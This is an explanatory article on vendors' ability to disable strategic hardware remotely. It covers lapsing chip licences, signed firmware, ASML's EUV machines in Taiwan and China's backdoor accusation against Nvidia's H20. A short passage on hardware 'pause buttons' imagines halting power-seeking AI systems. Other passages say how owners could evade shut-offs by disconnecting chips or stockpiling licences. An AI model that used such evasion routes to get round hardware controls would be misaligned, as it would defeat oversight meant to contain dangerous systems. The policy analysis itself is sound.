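# Remote disabling of chips, chipmaking machines and other strategic hardware by their vendors, and the distrust it causes

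## How a vendor can switch off a machine it has already sold

Remote disabling means making hardware stop working, or work much worse, without touching it. The vendor, which made and sold the machine and often services it, is usually the one able to do this. Governments take an interest when the hardware is strategic, meaning that its loss would damage a country's economy, defence or infrastructure and few suppliers can replace it. The power to disable such equipment gives its holder leverage, whether the holder uses it or only threatens to. It also gives every buyer a reason to look for another supplier. Which effect is larger is an open question, and much of the argument concerns two kinds of machine.

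An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for data centres. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI through its hardware, lists only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as dominant makers of advanced processors as of 2023. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, as defined by performance thresholds. The aim, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), is to limit military and surveillance use by adversaries. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed a licence to ship advanced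 chips to any data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies from countries that may not buy the chips.

EUV machines come one step earlier in the supply chain. They use extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips onto silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The Next Web's *ASML could reportedly brick its machines in Taiwan if China invades* (2024) identifies TSMC as ASML's biggest customer for them. Export restrictions cover the machines too, because a country that could buy them could in time make the chips that the other rules bar it from buying.

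### Sending a command

The most direct way for a vendor to disable a machine is to send it an instruction to stop, or a software update that contains one, over the network. The vendor signs the message with a secret number called a private key. The device checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, and then carries out the instruction.

A disabling message can take effect within seconds, or at the next restart if the update requires one. A second message can undo the first if the device can still receive it. Because the method depends on a network connection, an owner can block the message by unplugging the cable before it arrives, and a smuggler or an occupying army has good reason to do so. Petrie (2025) chose a different design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, arguing that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips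 in unknown places, behind physical shielding and away from the internet.

### Letting a licence lapse

Petrie's alternative turns the default round, so that the device stops unless fresh permission arrives. Engineers call such an arrangement a deadman's switch. The permission is a usage licence, signed and limited in time or in amount of work. In Petrie's design the steps are these:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. It generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
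2. The owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, which could be a domestic regulator or a group of countries under a treaty.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone, and sends it back.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the circuits under the licence's control halt.

Without the nonce, an owner could feed the chip the same old licence for ever.

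How quickly a chip stops depends on how much use each licence allows. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample licence for 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days, and the authoriser could not stop it before then. Shorter licences would stop a chip sooner, but they would add paperwork and increase the risk that a network fault halts a legitimate user. Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that each chip prove it has used up its earlier licences before the regulator grants new ones.

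When a licence lapses, a vendor can reduce a machine's performance in stages instead of stopping it at once. Nvidia already does this with software that lets several users share one GPU. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, the GPU starts at full capability, but after 20 minutes without a licence the software caps graphics at 15 frames per second. After 24 hours the cap falls to 3, and CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing, stops working. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* adds that the restrictions end once the user acquires a licence. This is an ordinary commercial measure against unpaid use, and it applies to virtual desktops and workstation graphics, not to every Nvidia chip. But it shows that customers will accept a lapsing licence when they know about it and the price suits them.

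Disconnecting the device does not help the owner, because it stops running when it receives no new licence. Petrie suggests that owners who keep their chips off all networks could apply for licences by email. An owner who wants to run a chip without a licence has to attack the chip itself. A stopped chip can be restarted as long as somebody can still sign licences. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, the chips would never run again, so Petrie wants backups in several places.

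### Withdrawing service

Some machines cannot run for long without the vendor's engineers, parts, software or data. The vendor can disable these machines without a switch by withholding that support, either by its own choice or on a government's orders. This vulnerability is called service dependence. The effect might come within weeks for a machine that wears out parts quickly, but take years for one that sits in a cabinet.

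British telephone networks give an example of the slow kind, in which an owner with warning can use the time to replace or upgrade equipment. Equipment from the Chinese company Huawei relied on an old operating system from another firm, and mainstream support for it ended in 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the circuit boards kept working but became easier to attack, and that Huawei and the operators set about replacing or upgrading them, often by sending a technician to each site. They had dealt with 17% of the boards by the end of 2019 and a further 35% during 2020. Another 23% reached the end of their supported life, and a quarter were still waiting.

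The vendor can end the cutoff by resuming supply, but the owner can't recover the lost production. Disconnecting the machine from the network doesn't help the owner, who can only stock spare parts, train engineers or find another supplier.

### The signed update

Public debate uses the terms "kill switch" and "backdoor" loosely. A kill switch is a feature deliberately built in to let an outside command stop the hardware. A backdoor is a way into a device that its owner does not know about or cannot close. A vendor could describe a kill switch openly in the manual, and a backdoor might be used only for spying.

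Telemetry is data that a device sends about its own state. Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, Fleet Intelligence, collects data on power use, temperature and faults through a program that, according to Nvidia, changes nothing on the machine. Location verification checks where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. An answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under a million dollars to set up and run for several years.

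Telemetry and location verification can help disable a machine only if its permission to run depends on their results. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a chip that would shut off its key functions after detecting that it had crossed an unauthorised border. A boot lock keeps a chip from starting without authorisation. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that one American lawmaker proposed requiring both location verification and boot restrictions.

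Signed firmware is the hard case because it fits none of these definitions. Firmware is the code closest to the hardware and the first to run when a device starts. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, will not start until a security component has confirmed that its firmware is authentic. The chip also has rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and stops older versions from loading. Both features protect the owner by preventing a hacker from installing doctored firmware or restoring a version with a known security flaw.

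But the same features mean that only the vendor can write firmware the chip will accept. If the vendor signs a version that won't compute without a licence, the chip will accept it, the counter will move up, and the owner will be unable to return to the earlier version. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes this for chips that customers already have. It estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and deployment within a year. Petrie thinks the programming is probably simpler than it was for the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some products in 2021, which had to tell one kind of work from another. So **a vendor that can push signed firmware to a device can in principle disable it, even if nobody designed a kill switch**.

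Whether the vendor can disable the hardware remotely depends on what "push" means here. It can if updates install themselves, but an owner who has to install them can decline and go without security fixes. Petrie expects that owners would need a reason to agree, and suggests legal compulsion, warranty terms or easier approval for future purchases. A capable owner might also break the lock after installing the update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates firmware licences on current chips as very unlikely to be secure against states.

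### Denials and accusations

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies all three things in its title. It supports optional software that the user controls but opposes controls hardwired into the chip, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The denial may well be true, but it covers only what the chip contains today. A buyer may also worry about what the vendor could do through next year's update, perhaps under orders from its government.

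If a vendor invited inspectors in, they would have to read the source code, confirm that the firmware in the shipped product came from that code, check that the silicon matches the design, and repeat much of this after each update. Britain has tried the software half of this with Huawei. A dedicated evaluation centre opened in November 2010, and ten years later it had 39 staff, whom the oversight board called world-class. Yet during 2020 Huawei met the standard for linking source code to the products in use for only eight product builds, though this was on schedule and Huawei had promised the same for all its official releases from that December. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018), the board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could contain the risks in the long term. A year later it found further defects and ruled out Chinese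 state interference as their cause, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post, but its assurance remained as limited as before.

Chips are even harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the problems of gaining confidence in their security features as severe and unsolved. It suggests that extensive disclosure of designs might help, but few vendors will want to give their designs to a rival power. Nvidia offers a daily check that a GPU's firmware is genuine, but the check compares the firmware with Nvidia's reference values and relies on Nvidia's keys. It can show a customer that nobody else has altered the firmware, but it can't reassure a customer who distrusts Nvidia itself.

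Accusing a vendor of hiding a kill switch is much easier than disproving the accusation, because hardware can be built to be disabled remotely and the charge is plausible even without a leaked document. In the dispute covered by CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia could deny the charge but had no quick way to disprove it. Because such denials are hard to check, a vendor that is lying is also harder to catch.

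### What the power is for

People who want such a power have three purposes in mind, and a mechanism that suits one may be useless for another.

Enforcing export controls means making a smuggled or stolen chip worthless to its holder. A delay of a few days does little harm, but the holder will cut the connection, so most proposals rely on licences. Denying equipment to an invader has to happen within hours, and the owner may be on the vendor's side. For example, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that both ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the EUV machines in Taiwan. The South China Morning Post ran the account as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*.

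The third purpose is to halt AI systems in an emergency. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the lapsing licence a "pause button" for chips already in use. The pause has to apply to careful and careless owners alike and be reversible, because owners will want to use their chips again.

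### Five questions

The same questions apply to a lithography machine, a fighter jet and a tractor:

1. **Who holds the power?** It may be the vendor, the vendor's government, or several parties who must agree. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disabling as political: many states will not accept one authority with its hand on the switch.
2. **Does the buyer know of it?** A term in a contract and a discovery by the buyer's own engineers have very different effects on trust.
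3. **Can an outsider check?** If not, the buyer has only the vendor's word.
4. **Has it been used?** Many of the best-known powers rest on reports and inference, and a threat that nobody has carried out may not work as described.
5. **What did buyers do?** They may protest and keep buying, demand safeguards, or turn to substitution, which means moving to another supplier or to home-made equipment to escape the vendor's power.

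## ASML's lithography machines in Taiwan

Owners usually dislike a vendor's power to disable their machines because they would lose the use of them. In Taiwan, that power is meant to deny the machines to an invading army. The island makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips through TSMC, whose factories (fabs) depend on EUV machines. If China took Taiwan, it would also take equipment that export controls have kept from it since 2019.

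### The report of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan inaugurated a president whom Beijing had called an "instigator of war", the news agency Bloomberg published its report that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines, citing people who spoke on condition of anonymity. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) has the original opening, and Bangkok Post printed a fuller text. The sources made these claims:

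- Two people said that American officials had privately raised the danger of a Chinese attack with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts.
- Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They added that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.
- An EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates. The sources said that as part of this work ASML could force a shut-off, which would act as a kill switch.

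Spokespeople for ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not answer emails.

So the public evidence for the switch is unnamed people's account of what ASML told a worried government. ASML may well have told the truth, but nobody has described a test. The sources also did not explain how long a shut-off would take, whether ASML could reverse it, or who would give the order. When discussing which customers it may supply, ASML (2025) told the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur that national security is a responsibility of governments. That suggests it would wait for instructions from The Hague before disabling any machines.

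The report has much less on TSMC. Its first sentence says the company has ways to disable the machines, but the rest doesn't describe any. It quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who told CNN in 2022, "If there is a military invasion you will render TSMC factory non-operable." Bloomberg took this as a hint about the machines, but Liu didn't mention a switch, and his words could equally refer to a loss of foreign supplies.

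Retellings soon went beyond what Bloomberg had reported. Evertiq's *ASML: we can disable our machines remotely* attributed the sources' claim to the company itself. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) added that TSMC had given the same assurances as ASML, which Bloomberg had not reported. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), a machine-written summary in an incident database, called the shut-off "AI-enabled". People who speak of a "self-destruct" go further still, since Bloomberg's sources described stopping the machines and did not mention breaking them.

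### What could stop an EUV machine

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and mirrors guide the resulting light through a vacuum to the silicon. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of interdependent processes with tolerances often smaller than an atom. A small error in alignment, temperature or vibration leads to more defective chips.

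According to ASML's website, as quoted in The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024), embedded software with millions of lines of code "steers and controls" all of the company's lithography systems. The article suggests that one of those lines contains a kill switch, but presents this as a guess. The guess is reasonable, but ASML may not need dedicated code, because an ordinary update could stop the laser from starting. An update could also shift a calibration slightly, so that the machine seems to run normally but prints bad chips. Nobody has reported that ASML has prepared either kind of update.

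The network link is better documented, because ASML described it in 2026 while defending itself against an American accusation. In a paper for officials in Washington, which Bloomberg saw, ASML said it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its EUV machines. ASML would therefore notice if soldiers pulled out the cable, but the machine would not necessarily stop. It would stop only if its software worked like a usage licence that expires unless renewed, and no source has claimed that it does.

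Even with the remote connection cut, the machines would still depend on ASML for servicing. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML has since made a milder version of this claim, saying that the machines need constant servicing. There is no public figure for how many days or weeks they could run without new parts from ASML, though a fab with a large stock of spares could keep them running longer.

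The answer also depends on TSMC's own staff. ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which the customers do part of the routine maintenance and have access to their machines' systems. This could be one of the "ways" that Bloomberg attributed to TSMC, because staff with that access could presumably shut a machine down on the spot. It also means that some of the people who know how to keep the machines running are in Taiwan. An occupier who persuaded or forced them to work might get more production out of the fabs than one who depended on engineers flown in from the Netherlands.

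### Would it deter an invasion?

Liu's remark is a short public version of an argument that works only if China wants the fabs in working order, believes they would stop if it invaded, and would let that belief affect its decision.

The first premise has some support. Beijing has made technological self-sufficiency a national priority, and TSMC's fabs contain the EUV machines that China cannot buy. However, China claimed Taiwan long before anyone shipped an EUV machine, and Xi Jinping argues for unification on other grounds, so the fabs may be only an added benefit. China might even see some advantage in fabs that nobody can use. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that a Chinese takeover of TSMC would be "absolutely devastating" for America's chip supply. Disabling the machines would do much of the same damage, and China, which already cannot buy the best chips, might bear the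 loss more easily than the United States, which relies on them.

The second premise is stronger, though the switch adds little to it. A Chinese planner has good reasons to doubt the switch, because the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources and a quick raid on the network might defeat it. The order to use it might also come late or never, since disabling TSMC's machines would cut off Nvidia and Apple. A Dutch minister could have many reasons to wait during a blockade, or during a half-finished invasion with talks under way. But the planner could expect trouble even without a switch. Evertiq thought the specialists who keep the machines running were unlikely to stay in Taiwan through an invasion, and wrote that the machines would stop working without them.

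This weakens the third premise. If the fabs would fail anyway for lack of parts and engineers, the switch would only prevent the production that could happen before then. A government that has weighed war over Taiwan for decades is unlikely to change its mind over a few weeks of chips. The switch makes more sense as a way to deny equipment to an invader once deterrence has failed. It would keep an occupier from stockpiling advanced chips or learning from the machines by watching them run.

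The switch would matter more if China learned to service EUV machines itself. Withholding parts and engineers would then be much less effective, and a command that locked the software might be the only way left to stop China from using the machines. But China would also be closer to making its own machines and would need Taiwan's less.

### The machine that might be in China

In June 2026 ASML had to explain how much it knows about machines it has sold. Bloomberg reported on 19 June that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that the US government believed an EUV machine could be in China. The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML’s top chip tools is in China* describes the claim more loosely, as being about a machine "or parts of one".

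ASML denied both versions. It said it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). It added that a machine the size of a school bus, weighing about 180 tonnes, could hardly be moved, let alone run, without ASML knowing.

ASML circulated a paper in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the paper listed 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. It also stated that customers cannot remove or relocate a machine without ASML because the handling is so specialised.

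Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment to China. They declined to show documents and did not say they had proof that a machine was running there. The Dutch trade minister told parliament on 10 July that the authorities were taking no enforcement action at that time (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). The minister agreed that unproven allegations should not steer Dutch export controls and refused to comment on an individual company. Neither the questions nor the answers mention remote disabling.

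The public evidence favors ASML in this dispute, at least over complete machines. Its argument is weaker for parts such as mirrors, which send no telemetry on their own, and for the 26 retired machines. ASML can't monitor a disconnected machine over a network, so it presumably relies on records of who took each retired machine apart and where the pieces went.

To defend itself, though, ASML had to disclose how closely it monitors its customers' equipment. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated the point in an interview. *ASML CEO富凯* (2026), a summary of the interview on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the company knows the location and running state of every EUV machine. ASML maintains that it cannot access customers' proprietary data, so it should be able to see the condition of a machine but not the chip designs. Even so, a vendor that can tell at once when a machine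 goes offline, and whose help the owner needs to move it, already has most of what it would need to enforce a shut-off. Washington considered this oversight too weak a guarantee, but other governments may one day object that it gives ASML too much control.

### Ending service on machines already sold

China is not known to have any EUV machines that ASML could switch off. It has many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light. The most advanced of these, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns. These machines also need ASML's help, and American officials have tried for years to stop ASML from providing it.

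Fortune (2024) reported in April that the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese firms had bought before Dutch controls took effect that January. The Dutch took a narrower step. Ministerial answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in its 2024–25 session explain that a wider licence requirement would also cover servicing and certain spare parts for less advanced machines, with the government deciding case by case whether to allow them.

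The MATCH Act, a bill with support from both parties in the US Congress, would make the usual answer no. In Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, the minister sets out how the drafts stood in May 2026:

1. The American government would press its allies to adopt controls covering whole countries, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with a presumption that regulators refuse every application.
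2. Companies could need a licence to maintain advanced equipment for certain users, including equipment they had already delivered. The same presumption of refusal would apply.
3. If the allies did not fall into line within a set period, the United States could impose the restrictions on their exports through its own law.

A member of parliament asked whether this would force ASML to break its service contracts. The minister did not answer directly, but objected strongly to the third step on the grounds that each country should be responsible for its own export controls. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government had formally rejected the bill by 18 November.

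The third step would also affect buyers, because Washington could end the maintenance of a Dutch machine that a chipmaker had bought under Dutch rules. ASML's customers would then have to trust both the Dutch government and the American one, which had no part in the sale. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries, and that China had announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help to apply such laws. If the bill passed, ASML could break American law by servicing a machine in Shanghai, but refusing could put it on the Chinese list.

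ASML's main argument against the bill is that it would help the company's future competitors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the bill would speed up China's development of rival technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. Fouquet says ASML has held close to 100% of China's lithography market for almost thirty years. He argues that by selling China machines more than a decade behind the best, ASML can keep both its Chinese customers and its technical lead, whereas shutting China out completely would only make it redouble its own efforts.

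ASML has a large financial stake in this, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But the reasoning holds up without relying on ASML's word. A chipmaker with working ASML machines has little reason to rely on an untried Chinese machine for production. If its ASML machines are going to fail for lack of parts, the untried machine becomes the safer choice, and its maker gets the customers and practice it needs to improve.

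However, Chinese substitutes are arriving before any ban. In July 2026 Reuters reported the launch of an advanced Chinese chipmaking machine (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). *Is China finally building chip machines that threaten ASML?* (Parikh, 2026), an investors' blog post that credits Reuters and The Information, describes it as an immersion DUV machine from a state-backed firm in Shanghai. The firm planned about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell by close to 13% in three trading days.

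That project must have taken years, so a bill that has not passed can't have caused it. Earlier export controls and Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency are likelier causes. Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that China will build its own machines with or without one, and that ASML's engineers keep Chinese fabs running in the meantime. The disagreement is about timing. A ban would hurt Chinese chipmakers soon, when a few dozen home-made machines could not make up the loss, and ASML would lose the Chinese market later. How soon the chipmakers would suffer depends on how long a DUV machine runs without service, and there is no public figure for that either.

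EUV machines are much harder to copy. Gilli and colleagues cite reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers at a Chinese laboratory had helped to produce a prototype, partly by reverse-engineering older equipment. They doubt that physical access to an EUV machine would be enough for China to reproduce it. A captured or smuggled machine would reveal components and some design choices, but China would still need experience in making the parts work together, long relationships with suppliers and the ability to maintain the finished machine. For chips at five nanometres and below, the class used for the best AI processors, they see no current alternative to ASML. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made seven-nanometre chips on DUV machines by printing several patterns on the same piece of silicon, but this method is expensive and produces more defective chips.

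### What the customers did

Orders for ASML's EUV machines show no sign that the 2024 report made buyers trust the company less. *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (Kotasthane, 2026) reports sales of €9.3 billion for the second quarter of 2026. ASML raised its forecast for the year from €36–40 billion to €43–45 billion and planned to expand capacity by 30% in each of the next two years. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) says that by October customers were eager to secure orders for 2030. TSMC declined to comment on the 2024 report and does not appear to have complained in public since.

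ASML's strong orders are due in large part to the lack of another supplier. A chipmaker worried about ASML's switch could avoid its machines only by giving up the most advanced chips, which would be ruinous during an AI boom. Strong orders are therefore poor evidence of trust, since a customer who resented the switch would place the same order as one who had never heard of it.

ASML's monopoly is a poorer explanation for the silence, because a customer with no alternative can still complain, ask for a contract that limits the vendor's power, or get its government to do so. TSMC may have done this privately. More likely it saw little to object to, because the only use anyone has described for the switch is against an army that had seized its fabs. Bloomberg also reported that TSMC can disable the machines itself, so it may not have seen ASML's power as an intrusion. Samsung and Intel have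 less reason to feel reassured, since nobody expects China to invade South Korea or Oregon, and a shut-off there would serve someone else's purpose. They have kept quiet too, perhaps because they think an order to shut off their machines is very unlikely.

China's chipmakers share no such interest with ASML, and they are beginning to have an alternative for DUV machines. China brought in 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expected about 20% in 2026. Lost trust could explain that fall, but so could export controls on what ASML sells there and booming sales elsewhere. Fouquet said in October that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong. For now, Chinese firms are buying what ASML may still sell them while a state-backed competitor prepares to replace ASML.

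## China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip

In July 2025 a Chinese regulator demanded that Nvidia explain backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and raised the possibility that the chip could be shut down remotely. Nvidia flatly denied the accusation, and nobody has shown that the H20 has a backdoor. Chinese officials still urged companies to avoid the chip, and in late 2026 they were still rationing a better one. ASML, by contrast, declined to comment on the report that it could shut down its machines in Taiwan, and appears to have lost no customers as a result of the report.

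### A chip made to fit the rules

The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to satisfy American export rules. Its overall computing power is about 20% of the H100's, according to *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

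Sales of the H20 began in late 2023. The Trump administration blocked them in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the reversal during a visit to Beijing, according to Tang's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). The company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips. China had accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

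On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors through which a manufacturer could control a device. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The same week, the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it told American agencies to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

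### What the regulator alleged

In the translation given by Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that serious security problems had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and hand over supporting material. The statement is only a few sentences long and does not name the experts or describe any fault in the chip.

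The regulator's wording was more careful than some of the coverage suggested. It never explicitly wrote that the H20 contained a shutdown feature, and a technology can be mature without being present in a particular product. Caixin Global's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) went further, reporting that the regulator had found a backdoor vulnerability because of technologies "built into the chip". The English text of *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, was more cautious. It said the chips "have been alleged" to pose risks, which leaves open who made the allegation.

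The regulator cited three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Each lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk, and Geopolitechs explains that such a summons does not normally count as a penalty. Any fines that followed would be at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial amount for Nvidia.

When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, it had not started a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been far more serious. China opened such a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and other Chinese firms became wary of them too. Chinese buyers could remember this when Nvidia was summoned.

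### Where the allegation came from

One of the lawmakers was Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In May 2025, he told Reuters about his plans to have American regulators require location verification and boot locks on exported AI chips. A chip security bill followed that month.

Foster told the news agency that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts agreed. Two people with direct knowledge said Google already tracked AI chips across its own data centres. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected tracking to show which country a chip was in, but little more.

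Reuters reported that the boot lock would be technically harder than tracking, and Foster said only that it was time to start discussing it. He wanted to ask chipmakers, "How would you actually implement this?", which suggests he did not believe the lock was already in the chip. The regulator therefore had good grounds for calling tracking mature, but it also applied that description to remote shutdown, about which Foster, the best-known American advocate, had been much more tentative.

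The unnamed experts may have been at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, whose report Yuyuan Tantian cited in an article ten days after the summons. According to the article, the report found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the functions that a government would need to control their use, although some were inactive. Signed firmware is probably the best example. This finding is closer to what the regulator claimed. But the report also discussed how Washington and its allies could get the missing functions built in, which suggests that the chips did not have them all.

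American supporters of tracking had good reason to stress how much of the technology Nvidia already possessed, because it made a legal requirement look cheap. In Beijing the same claim could pass for an admission. The Action Plan's phrase about "existing" features can't have helped. **Nvidia was losing trust over a switch that American politicians had proposed and nobody had shown to exist.**

China's accusation gained support two weeks later, when Reuters reported on 13 August that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of high-end chips to help build cases against smugglers. Schneider and Zhang, in *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?*, took this as proof that China's security services had been "onto something". They were right about tracking, but investigators had added these devices to gather evidence, so the report doesn't show whether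 Nvidia can remotely disable a chip. More worryingly for buyers, an honest vendor may not be enough, since a government agency can tamper with the goods in transit.

### How a backdoor could work, according to state media

China has published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The fullest public case is Yuyuan Tantian's article of 10 August, which describes three ways somebody could build one.

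The first is a hidden circuit in the part of the H20 that manages its power. Once the chip had run for a set time, or reached a certain temperature or voltage, the circuit could cut the power or push the voltage out of its safe range. The article gives the example of a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use. The circuit would need no network connection, so taking the chip offline would not protect it.

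The claim about a 500-hour timer is also the easiest to check against experience, because 500 hours is just under 21 days. If H20s had been failing after three weeks, their owners would have noticed. A chip that a Chinese data centre installed at the start of 2024 and ran without a break would have passed 14,000 hours by the time the article appeared. A much longer timer, or one that Nvidia added only to later batches, remains possible. An expert from the Chinese security firm Qianxin told the account that such a circuit would be fairly easy to add during production, but expensive.

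Changing the firmware that starts the chip would be cheaper. The altered firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation, then keep it from starting or limit its performance. The article's claim is well founded here, because Nvidia controls what firmware its chips will accept. The article also points out that the H20 goes almost entirely to Chinese buyers, so Nvidia could put a lock in the H20's firmware without stopping any customer's machine in Europe or the United States.

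The remaining route is CUDA, the Nvidia platform on which most AI software depends. Developers have to install new software to get its latest features. The article suggests that an update to the driver, the program an operating system uses to communicate with the chip, could carry the instruction that triggers a backdoor. This is also feasible, as it would be for any company whose drivers people install.

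This shows that a vendor could disable a chip like the H20. The article does not describe anyone opening an H20, testing one or finding suspicious code in its firmware. A Chinese laboratory that had found something would have had an obvious motive to publish it, although an intelligence agency might have kept it secret.

The article is much weaker when it tries to show intent. It points out that the Washington report suggested relaxing export controls for companies that build in the desired functions, and concludes that the permission to sell the H20 "raises significant concerns". It offers no evidence that Nvidia made such a deal. American officials had explained the permission more simply, saying that the H20 was an unimpressive chip whose return might slow Huawei's growth in China.

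### Nvidia's denial

On the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". In a commentary the next day, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" and demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*.

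Nvidia published a longer answer on 5 August, in a blog post in English and Chinese. It denied that its chips have kill switches but gave none of the proofs the newspaper wanted. It spent most of the post arguing that nobody should build kill switches, an argument better suited to Congress than to a Chinese regulator. In the post, Nvidia also praised "independent validation" as a principle but did not offer the H20 to anyone for inspection.

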